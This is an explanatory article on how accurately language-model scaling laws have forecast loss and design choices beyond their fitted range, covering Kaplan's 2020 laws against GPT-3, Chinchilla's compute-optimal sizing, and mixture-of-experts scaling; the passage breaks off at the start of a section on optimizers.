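# How well scaling predictions have held beyond the runs they were fitted on

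## What a scaling forecast is and how to score one

A scaling forecast is a prediction of how well a large AI model will perform, based on the results of smaller models that its developers trained first. Such forecasts are used mainly for language models, whose largest training runs cost too much to repeat. Developers use them to choose a design, to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on, and to notice when a run is going wrong. Each forecast relies on a scaling law, which is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss or score from its size, data or compute. Nothing guarantees that the formula still holds for a run a thousand times larger than any in the fit, so it has to be checked by comparing forecasts with the results of the runs they predicted.

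### Loss, compute and the curve

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) uses the common approximation C = 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six operations per parameter per token cover the forward and backward passes through the model. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train.

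Loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text that was not in the training data. A loss of 2.5 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 8%, and a loss of 2.1 means about 12%.

The curve that most forecasts of loss rely on has three fitted numbers:

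L(C) = E + A·C^(−b)

E is the floor, the loss that the curve approaches but never goes below. The remaining term, A·C^(−b), is the excess loss, the part that scaling can remove. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−b), so a larger b means faster progress. The floor exists because no model can predict text perfectly. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) defines it as the minimum loss in the limit of infinite model size and data. The paper gives each pairing of training data and test text its own floor, so a floor estimated on one corpus may not hold on another.

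The curve in C also depends on an assumption about how developers divide compute between model size N and data D. Pearce and Song start from the formula L = N_c/N^α + D_c/D^β + E and pick the split that gives the lowest loss for each compute budget. The excess loss, L − E, then falls as a power of compute with exponent αβ/(α+β). A large run with a different split can miss the curve even if the formula is right.

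Researchers found that loss was predictable before today's large models existed. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained translation, language, image and speech models at Baidu on increasingly large subsets of data. Error fell as a power law in all four fields, though the exponents for language models were small, about 0.06 to 0.09. They also sketched the full curve, in which error stays near the level of guessing when data is scarce, then falls as a power law, then flattens towards a floor. None of their real tasks had reached that last stage.

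### Making the forecast

The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix a recipe: the architecture, the data, the training algorithm, and a rule for choosing hyperparameters (the learning rate, the batch size and other settings that training itself does not adjust) at each size.
2. Train a series of small runs by that recipe and record the final loss of each. The span of sizes or compute that they cover is the fitted range.
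3. Choose the E, A and b that bring the curve closest to the measured losses.
4. Extend the curve to the compute of the planned run and read off the loss. That compute, divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit, is the extrapolation factor.
5. Train the large run by the same recipe and compare.

The second step is hard because the curve describes well-tuned models, and small models are difficult to tune. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, searched hundreds of hyperparameter settings at sizes from 4 million parameters up. With 4 settings per size they saw no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 they could see the law, but it extrapolated poorly. They needed 256 to get an accurate one. A forecast can therefore fail because the small runs were poorly tuned, even if the idea of a scaling law is sound.

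### Before the result or after it

An accurate forecast is more convincing if the forecaster committed to it before anyone knew the result. Such a prediction is called an advance forecast, and it is preregistered if it was also public by then. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began. This was an advance forecast, but it wasn't preregistered because it wasn't public before the result was known.

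In a held-out test, by contrast, the large runs are already finished. The researcher fits the curve to the smaller runs only and checks how well it predicts the large ones. Lourie and colleagues fitted their law on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to choose their method, and kept the 268 million size for the final check. They increased data in proportion to model size, so an eightfold larger model means an extrapolation factor of about 64. The mean squared error at the largest size was 0.00002, a typical miss of under 0.005 bits per character (they measure loss per character instead of per token). Researchers can also run many such tests on other people's models. *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* uses 485 published models to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws.

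A curve fitted afterward to all the runs, including the large ones, is weaker evidence than either. A good fit shows only that some curve of the chosen shape passes near the points, which is easy to achieve with three free parameters.

Advance forecasts deserve the most weight, mainly because fitting leaves so much room for choice. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out in *(Mis)Fitting* that the equation, the training setup and the optimisation method can each change the fitted law and the conclusions drawn from it. Most of the fifty-odd papers they surveyed left out details needed to reproduce the fit. Even careful work involves such choices. Lourie and colleagues dropped the two shortest training lengths from their fits because this improved the predictions at 67 and 134 million parameters. That is legitimate if the predictions are then tested at a separate model size, but otherwise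 it would amount to adjusting the method until it gave the known answer.

Held-out tests also have a selection problem, since they use runs that finished and that somebody thought worth keeping. A run that broke down halfway is missing from the data, whereas a forecast made in advance for that run would have visibly failed, provided the developer disclosed the failure.

However, a developer who has made an advance forecast may treat a large run's drift off the curve as a bug and keep tuning. Hestness and colleagues did this when their language models began to depart from the power law on larger slices of data. For large models, raising batch sizes and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. This is sensible engineering, but it means that a successful forecast partly reflects the effort spent making the run match it. Advance forecasts are also few, while held-out tests take little enough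 compute to repeat at many distances beyond the fitted runs.

### What a 1% error is worth

A common way to score a forecast is to express its error as a percentage of the loss. This makes the forecast look better than it is, because most of the loss is a floor that the developer can't reduce.

In a made-up model family with a loss floor of 1.7, an excess loss of 0.8 at compute 1 (in any unit) and an exponent of 0.1, the loss is 2.50 at compute 1 and about 2.34 at compute 10. At compute 1,000, the excess loss has halved to 0.40 and the loss is about 2.10. A forecaster who predicted no improvement between compute 10 and compute 1,000 would overestimate the loss by only 11%.

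A more telling score asks how much compute the error is equivalent to. Solving the curve for C gives the compute at which the family reaches any given loss:

C = (A / (L − E))^(1/b)

Suppose the run at compute 1,000 comes in 1% above the forecast, at a loss of 2.12. The extra 0.02 raises the excess loss by about 5%, and converting that ratio to compute raises it to the power 1/b, here 10. The curve predicts a loss of 2.12 at a compute of about 600, which is 40% less than the run used. The 1% error in loss is therefore equivalent to a factor of about 1.7 in compute.

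The conversion between excess loss and compute depends on the family. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) uses the same inversion to derive that halving the excess loss multiplies the compute by 2^(1/b), which is 1,024 in the example. Pearce and Song give an exponent of 0.178 for the data of the Chinchilla study, DeepMind's 2022 work on compute-optimal training. With that exponent, halving the excess loss multiplies the compute by about 49, and a 5% error in the excess loss corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in compute. The conversion also requires the loss floor, E, so it can be no more accurate than the estimate of E.

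If the forecaster leaves out the floor and fits a plain power law, L = A·C^(−b), to the runs at compute 1 and 10, the curve passes through both points exactly, with an exponent of about 0.03. At compute 1,000 it forecasts a loss of about 2.04, which is 3% too low. The family reaches that loss only at compute of about 5,500, so the forecast understates the compute required by a factor of 5.5. At compute somewhat below 500,000, the plain power law falls below 1.7, a loss that no model in the family can reach.

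The language-model scaling laws of 2020 had no floor in their compute curve and an exponent of 0.057, compared with Chinchilla's 0.178. Pearce and Song attribute the difference to the combination of the missing floor, smaller models and a different way of counting parameters. They recommend that future studies include a floor.

### How errors grow with distance

Including a floor does not settle where it lies. Two runs cannot determine three numbers, so in the example curves with quite different floors pass through the runs at compute 1 and 10:

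| Compute | True curve (floor 1.7) | Floor 1.5 | Floor 1.9 | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.34 | 2.34 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 | 2.08 | 2.13 | 2.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.90 | 1.84 | 1.99 | 1.66 |

A third run at compute 100 would not help much, because floors of 1.5 and 1.9 imply losses there that differ by less than 1%, and a little bad luck or poor tuning could hide the difference. At compute 1,000,000, the losses implied by the same two floors differ by almost 8%.

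Lourie and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They fitted the law several times to independent samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agree well near the data but diverge further out, because the estimates of the floor differ widely between samples. Far enough beyond the data, a loss forecast consists almost entirely of the estimated floor, which they regard as unreliable until the curve has visibly begun to flatten. The estimate can also change with the method. Pearce and Song list two published fits for Chinchilla, with a floor of 1.693 in the original and 1.817 in a later re-analysis.

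Whether two designs are fitted with separate floors or a common one can reverse a practical conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a workable range. Within the sizes they tested, putting the layers before each block scaled better. When each design had its own floor, the extended curves showed the other arrangement eventually doing better, but with a common floor it never caught up. They preferred putting the layers before each block, partly because that arrangement did better near the tested sizes and was easier to tune.

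Even with the floor known, distance magnifies errors. The fit is then a straight line through the logarithms of the excess losses, and Lourie and colleagues use the standard formula for how one bad point tilts such a line. With K sizes equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, an error ε at size number j shifts the forecast i steps further up by

ε · [1/K + 12(j − m)(j + i − m) / (K(K² − 1))], where m = (K + 1)/2

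For four sizes and an error at the largest, the bracket equals 0.7 + 0.3i. If each step doubles the model, a 1% error in the excess loss at 34 million parameters becomes about 1.6% at 268 million and 3.7% at around 34 billion. An error at the smallest size has nearly as large an effect in the opposite direction, with factors of −1.1 and −3.2 at the same two model sizes. Errors near the middle of the fitted range have much less effect.

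The minus sign matters because too little tuning can only leave a loss too high, and this affects small models most. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best attainable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If the smallest models are the worst tuned, the fitted line is too steep and the forecast is too optimistic. More data in the fit does help. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), the relative error of the forecast tended to fall as more runs and more compute went into the fit.

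Some forecasts come with an error band, which may not cover every source of error. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) computes a 95% interval by carrying the uncertainty of the fitted numbers forward to the larger scale. This interval widens with distance, as it should, but the method assumes that the curve has the right shape. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes a related method, which refits the curve to resampled runs and reports the spread. The spread captures the uncertainty of the curve but not the scatter of new runs around it, so the interval is too narrow. The paper instead proposes predicting finished runs above a cut-off and building the interval from the actual errors. Those runs have to lie along the direction of the forecast, so a forecast about larger models needs errors from larger models. Errors collected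 at an extrapolation factor of 10 are still weak evidence about a factor of 1,000, and a developer training its largest model yet has no finished runs of that size to calibrate on.

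## GPT-3 and the 2020 language-model scaling laws

In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. It is over 100 times as large as the largest model used to fit the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers had published four months earlier, so its loss tested those laws far outside their fitted range. The researchers had also calculated a point at which their laws would contradict each other, and GPT-3 was just below it.

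### The laws and the runs behind them

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture GPT-3 also uses, on a collection of web pages called WebText2. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The parameter counts exclude embedding parameters, which turn tokens and positions into lists of numbers. Excluding these made models of different depths follow a single trend instead of separate ones.

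They fitted a separate power law, with no floor, for each thing that can hold the loss back:

| What limits the loss | Fitted law | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | Ample data, training almost to convergence |
| Training tokens, D | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | Large model, training stops when test loss stops falling |
| Compute, C | L = (1.6 × 10⁷ / C)^0.057 | Best model size for each C, fixed batch size |
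| Compute, C, adjusted | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | Best model size for each C, small batches |

Compute here is measured in petaflop/s-days. One is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Under the adjusted law, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

The two compute laws differ in how they treat the batch, the set of tokens that a model processes before each update to its parameters. Batches above a critical size waste compute, and that size grows as the loss falls. In most runs, Kaplan and colleagues used batches of about half a million tokens, which were too large for models with a high loss. They recommended making predictions with the adjusted law, which estimates the compute that each run would have needed with much smaller batches.

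"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reported no bend at the upper end of any trend, although it predicted that the loss would level off eventually. It also offered no theory to explain the laws, and warned that this made it difficult to know when to trust them.

### GPT-3 against the trend

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The largest, GPT-3, took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute to train. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for the standard length in the January study, would have taken about 14, so the extrapolation in compute was roughly 270-fold.

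The main evidence is a plot of validation loss against compute in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper. The plot also includes six smaller models, with as few as 100,000 parameters. The power law continued for about two more orders of magnitude of compute, with what the paper calls "only a slight (if any) departure".

This was partly an advance forecast. The GPT-3 paper's list of contributions credits Kaplan and McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would show continued gains, and with using scaling laws to guide the choice of model and data size. The general law was also public before the GPT-3 paper. But the January study did not state a loss for a planned 175-billion-parameter model, and Brown and colleagues describe the match without giving a percentage error, so the size of the forecast's error is not well documented.

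Under the adjusted law, a loss 1% above the curve is equivalent to using about 20% more compute than necessary. A 3% miss is equivalent to using 1.8 times as much compute as necessary, though it still looks slight on a plot covering many orders of magnitude. Even the variation between repeated runs, which Kaplan and colleagues put at roughly 0.02 in loss, corresponds to a difference of about 25% in compute at GPT-3's scale.

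The January formulas can be evaluated at GPT-3's size. Besides the laws in the table above, there are two that combine limits. One covers parameters and tokens:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^(0.076/0.103) + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103

The other covers parameters and training steps, where S is the number of steps the run would have needed with very large batches:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

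GPT-3 took about 94,000 steps with batches of 3.2 million tokens, which converts to an S of about 18,000.

| Formula | Loss at GPT-3's values |
|---|---|
| Parameters alone | 1.60 |
| Tokens alone | 1.64 |
| Parameters and tokens | 1.66 |
| Parameters and steps | 1.77 |
| Compute, fixed batch size | 1.61 |
| Compute, adjusted | 1.76 |

The first two figures are too optimistic because each ignores every limit but one. The formula for parameters and steps accounts for GPT-3's training having stopped well before convergence, and it agrees with the adjusted compute law to within 0.01. Following the January paper's advice would therefore have given a forecast of about 1.76. The other compute law would have given 1.61, which is 9% lower. The two compute laws were fitted to the same experiments and their exponents differ by only 0.007, but at GPT-3's scale the gap between their forecasts is equivalent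 to a factor of six in compute under the adjusted law.

Comparing these numbers with GPT-3's measured loss would still not be a clean test, because the constants were fitted on WebText2. GPT-3's training mix was 60% filtered Common Crawl (a large scrape of the web) and only 22% WebText2, with the rest from books and Wikipedia, and some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. GPT-3 also processed passages of up to 2,048 tokens, twice the length in the January study, and tokens late in a passage are easier to predict because more text precedes them. A measured loss of 1.76 could therefore come from a model that was worse than predicted but tested on easier text.

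The slope is a fairer comparison. Kaplan and colleagues tested their WebText2 models on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, and found that the loss on each differed from the loss on WebText2 by a nearly constant amount as both fell. If that pattern also holds for models trained on a different mix, new data should shift the line up or down without changing its slope much. In that case, the GPT-3 plot is good evidence that loss kept falling as a power law as compute grew by another factor of a few hundred, but weak evidence for the particular constants published in January 2020.

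### Where the laws contradict each other

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. Their rule for allocating compute puts most of any increase into a larger model, so the amount of data grows slowly. At some point the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for that amount of text. The point where the two laws cross can be derived in five steps, with compute C measured in petaflop/s-days.

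1. The adjusted compute law can be written as L = 2.66 · C^(−0.050).
2. The best model size is N = 1.3 × 10⁹ · C^0.73, and the matching amount of data is D = 2 × 10¹⁰ · C^0.27. Ten times the compute therefore buys a model about 5.4 times larger but only 1.9 times as much data.
3. Putting this D into the data law gives L = 2.12 · C^(−0.026), the lowest loss that so much text should allow.
4. The first curve starts higher but falls faster. The two meet where C^0.024 = 2.66 / 2.12 = 1.25, which gives a C of about 1.1 × 10⁴.
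5. At that compute, the model has about 1.2 × 10¹² parameters and the loss is about 1.67.

The paper rounds the crossing to 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token (nats are the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). The token figure is about four times what step 2 gives. Elsewhere the paper uses a slightly different data rule, D = 4 × 10¹⁰ · C^0.26, which allows for the extra tokens used when training at the critical batch size. This rule moves the crossing to about 10⁵ petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.49 nats per token.

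The crossing can shift this much because the two curves are nearly parallel. Raising the compute curve by 1% moves the crossing by about 50%. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this sensitivity, giving an uncertainty of an order of magnitude in either direction. GPT-3's compute was a factor of 2.7 below their central estimate but well above the lower end of that range, so the absence of an obvious bend at GPT-3 is weak evidence about whether the breakdown was real.

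"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives two interpretations of the crossing. The cautious one is that at least one of the laws must fail at or before that point. The bolder one, presented as a conjecture, is that models there would have extracted all the reliable information in natural-language text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of how unpredictable text is, and the loss would level off at or before the crossing.

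### What happened past the crossing

The 2020 laws wrongly assumed that training data should grow slowly with compute (C), as C^0.27. The Chinchilla study found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Pearce and Song show that if the best model size grows as C^a, the data grows as C^(1−a), so an exponent of 0.5 for model size means that data also grows as C^0.5. The loss that the data law allows then falls as C^(−0.0475), almost as fast as the compute law's C^(−0.050). Starting from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, the two curves would not meet until compute had grown by more than ten further orders of magnitude. The 2020 laws did contradict each other, but because of their rule for dividing compute between model size and data, not because of a limit of language models.

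Later models went past the predicted crossing and kept improving. When Meta announced Llama 3 in April 2024, it reported that the 70-billion-parameter version was still improving after 15 trillion tokens. That run used about 73,000 petaflop/s-days by the approximation C = 6ND. This is seven times the compute and fifteen times the data predicted for the crossing, with a model less than a tenth of the predicted size.

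Llama 3 is evidence against the idea that more training stops helping near 10⁴ petaflop/s-days. It does not confirm the 2020 exponents, because it used different data and was much smaller than the model that would give the lowest loss for its compute. Later fits that include a floor on the loss bend gradually instead of stopping at a crossing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between regimes.

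The conjecture about 1.7 nats is harder to judge. The two published estimates of the loss floor for Chinchilla are close to that value, but Chinchilla used different text and a different tokenizer from the 2020 models, so the agreement may well be a coincidence.

### Smooth loss, uneven tasks

Brown and colleagues also tested whether the smooth trend in loss carried over to useful tasks. They mostly report few-shot results, in which the prompt contains some worked examples and the model's parameters stay fixed. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot accuracy rose steadily with size. Individual tasks behaved very differently from one another, as these percentages of correct answers show:

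| Task | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 32.1 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 50.9 | 56.3 | 49.5 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
| Spelling reversed words correctly | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Of the four tasks, only TriviaQA would have allowed a forecaster to make a reasonable guess about GPT-3 from the smaller models. Scores on two-digit addition rose from 12% to 56% between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, while the parameter law implies that this near-doubling in size reduces loss by about 5%. On RTE, which has two possible answers, the smaller models were close to guessing, and their scores rose and fell as size increased. Even GPT-3 failed almost completely on reversed words.

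On some tasks, the scores of smaller models did not indicate how GPT-3 would perform. On ANLI, a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another, every model smaller than GPT-3 scored at about chance, while GPT-3 reached 40% on the third round, where guessing gives 33%. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 itself scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, and trying several phrasings of the question did not help.

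The jumps may be less abrupt than they look. The GPT-3 family has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a more than 13-fold gap in both size and compute. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80% across that gap, and there is no data on whether the rise was sudden or steady. The arithmetic tests also counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right, and later researchers have argued that such scoring can make gradual progress look sudden. Either way, a forecaster could not have worked out from a perfect prediction of GPT-3's loss that the model would be able to add three-digit numbers but not reverse a word.

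## Design rules from small runs that failed at larger scale

A design chosen from small runs, such as a model size, a sparse architecture or a training algorithm, can be wrong even when the loss follows its predicted curve, because the curve describes only that design and doesn't show how much better another would have done. In the cases below, the small runs fixed a setting whose best value changes with scale, or may have tuned it badly.

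### Model size

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, but the Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), estimated that it grows only as about C^0.5.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent in three ways.

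1. They trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave an exponent of 0.50.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of various sizes at each, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. This gave 0.49.
3. They fitted the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the runs and calculated the best size from it. This gave 0.46.

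They then extended the results to the budget of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, which took 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train. That is about 190 times the largest budget in the second method.

| At Gopher's budget | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | 480–800 billion | 120–200 billion | 0.15–0.4 |
| Gopher, as trained | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
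| Hoffmann, training curves | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Hoffmann, fitted formula | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 60 |
| Chinchilla, as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The range for the Kaplan rule depends on the batch size. The upper end is based on all of Gopher's compute and the lower end on half of it, because training at the critical batch size takes about twice the minimum compute.

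The two rules give similar model sizes at small scale. For 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, the training-curve method gives a best size of 1 billion parameters and the Kaplan rule gives 1.0 to 1.7 billion. The ratio between the two sizes grows by a factor of 1.7 with each tenfold increase in compute, so at Gopher's compute budget they differ by a factor of 7 to 12.

The loss curve would not have exposed the error early on, because loss changes little near the best size. Suppose that α and β are equal. At the best size the two terms of the excess loss are then equal too, and a model that is k times too large, trained on k times too little data, has an excess loss higher by the factor

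(k^α + k^(−α)) / 2

The compute exponent of 0.178 that Pearce and Song give for Chinchilla implies an α of about 0.36. The factor can then be converted to compute as before:

| Model too large by a factor of | Increase in excess loss | Compute used, relative to the best design with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 12% | 1.9 times |
| 7 | 25% | 3.5 times |
| 12 | 42% | 7.1 times |

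A developer who kept following the Kaplan rule would still see a smooth loss curve. But the shortage of data would eventually account for most of the excess loss, which would then fall roughly as C^(−0.10) instead of C^(−0.18). Without a competing design for comparison, the slower decline would look like ordinary slow progress.

Hoffmann and colleagues made the comparison by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts. On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 7.16, against 7.75 for Gopher, which means its loss was lower by 0.08, or about 4%. Chinchilla's larger training set was more likely to include some of the test passages, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on tasks where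 this was less of a concern. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%, and Chinchilla did worse on only 4 of 62 tasks.

The result supports the direction of the forecast more than its exact value. Two large runs can't show whether a model with 40 or 100 billion parameters would have done even better. Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in its optimizer, its mix of the same data sources and, slightly, its tokenizer. Hoffmann and colleagues say that the change of optimizer alone improved the loss, so model size can't explain the whole gap. Gopher was also much smaller than the Kaplan rule would recommend, so comparing it with Chinchilla doesn't directly test that rule. The direct comparison of the two rules was at 10²¹ operations, where the model sized by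 the newer rule did clearly better.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the discrepancy mainly on the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate normally falls during training, and Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models. The loss partway through such a run is higher than the final loss of a run planned to end at that point, which makes training on less data look worse than it is. Kaplan and colleagues' models were also smaller, many under 100 million parameters, and the relation between compute and best model size bends slightly as compute grows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also blames the use of results from unfinished training. Pearce and Song point to the decision to leave out embedding parameters, which are a large share of a small model. How much each cause contributed is less certain than the finding that 0.73 was too high.

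The method of fixed compute budgets became a standard planning tool. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta fitted it to runs of up to 10²² operations and extrapolated to a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵. The method predicted a best size of about 402 billion parameters, and Meta built a model with 405 billion. Meta did not train a competing size at the same compute, so the result doesn't test the prediction. The choice was still fairly safe, because loss changes little with model size near the best size. By the calculation above, a model 1.5 times too large would have only about 1% more excess loss.

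Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter minimises loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out. But a developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run.

The newer rule has weaknesses of its own. For the exponent of 0.46, Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455, which excludes the estimates from their other two methods. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt using partly reconstructed data, challenged their confidence intervals. More recently, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, questioned the formula itself. It adds a term for model size to a term for data, so the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. They raise the sum to a fitted power k:

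L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, the formula is the same as the Chinchilla formula. For other values of k, model size and data interact. On the largest held-out runs in the paper's own collection, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On a second, public collection, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

The change matters for design because the best number of tokens per parameter varies with compute C as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), so a small change in the fitted exponents α and β has a larger effect the further the formula is extrapolated. Videau and colleagues report that the ratios from the two formulas differ by up to 100-fold at the compute of the largest current models. Their ratio followed the measured trend better where they could check it, but the 100-fold gap is an extrapolation because their runs stop at about 10²² operations.

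### Sparse models

A mixture-of-experts model, also called a routed model, has several versions of some of its layers, called experts, and a small router that chooses which of them processes each token. The model can have many more parameters than an ordinary dense model for nearly the same compute per token. It also needs more memory and is more complex, so a developer deciding whether to use one needs to know if the benefit lasts as models grow.

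Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, tried to answer this with 168 models, including dense ones for comparison. They used three routing methods, six base sizes and up to 512 experts. The base size, N, is the number of parameters that any one token uses. With E as the number of experts, the core of their formula is

log L = a·log N + b·log E + c·log N·log E + d

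The final version of the fitted law also makes the effect of the number of experts level off when there are hundreds of them. The gain from adding experts depends on b + c·log N, where N is the base model's size. The fitted b is negative, so more experts lower the loss, but c is positive, so the gain shrinks as N grows. With 64 experts and the best routing method, the law gives a loss about 14% below the dense model's at a base size of 15 million parameters, and about 8% below it at 1.3 billion.

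The gain reaches zero at N = 10^(−b/c). Clark and colleagues put this cutoff at 937 billion parameters for the best routing method, and at 85 and 83 billion for the other two. Because the ratio is an exponent, a small error in c can change the cutoff greatly. For the best method, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009 to three decimal places. Values of c between 0.0085 and 0.0095 round to 0.009, but they give cutoffs from about 5 trillion down to about 230 billion parameters.

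The cutoff applies to a model's base size, not its total parameters. A model with a base size of 937 billion and 64 experts would have tens of trillions of parameters in all. Clark and colleagues presented the figure as good news for routing, which they expected to remain useful up to that base size.

The more basic problem was that every model in the study trained on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. This is about 8,700 tokens per parameter at a base size of 15 million parameters and 100 at 1.3 billion. At the cutoff of 937 billion, it would be 0.14, less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's ratio. The law was therefore fitted on models with plenty of data for their size and extended to models with very little for their size. A developer with enough compute to train a base model as large as the cutoff would use far more data.

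Clark and colleagues warned that their numbers applied only at 130 billion tokens and that the cutoff should rise with more tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the routing study, made the same criticism a month later. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares six mixture-of-experts scaling laws, of which only Clark and colleagues' has no term for data.

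Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, let the training length vary. They trained over 100 models with up to 3.7 billion parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens. They also varied the size of the experts through a quantity called granularity, G. At G = 1, an expert is as large as the dense layer it replaces. At G = 8, each expert is an eighth of that size and eight times as many process each token, so the number of active parameters stays the same. Their law is

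L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N now counts all the parameters except embeddings. After fitting it without the best-performing 20% of models, they predicted the results with a typical error of 0.019 in loss, compared with 0.015 for the full fit.

The cutoff disappeared when model size, data and granularity were optimized for each compute budget. A dense model needed 20 times as much compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ operations, and over 40 times as much to match one trained with more than 10²⁵. The second figure is much less reliable because it applies to models trained with thousands of times more compute than any run in the fit.

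Krajewski and colleagues explain the earlier cutoff by saying that mixture-of-experts models need longer training, so dense models do better when both have far too little data. Their published constants don't support this. At 130 billion tokens and 1 trillion active parameters, their formulas give a loss of about 2.0 for a dense model and 1.7 for a mixture with standard-sized experts, so their fit disagrees with the older one even at the older study's token count. There is a strong case for letting data grow with the model, but this difference in method may not fully explain why the two studies reached opposite conclusions.

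Developers have since built very large models of this type. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about 1 trillion and uses 32 billion. Moonshot AI trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 120 times as many as the models in the 2022 study. The open research project Marin has also adopted the design for some of its runs. Developers therefore still consider routing worthwhile at around 25 times the base sizes that Clark and colleagues could test. The active sizes of these models are far below the 937-billion cutoff, so they don't test it.

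### Optimizers

Kimi K2 also departed from the usual optimizer, the algorithm that turns each batch's errors into changes to the parameters. Most language models use AdamW, which scales the change to each parameter separately. Kimi K2 used a variant of Muon, which treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. Researchers proposing new optimizers have often claimed that their optimizers reach the same loss as AdamW 1.4 to 2 times as fast, mostly based on small models.

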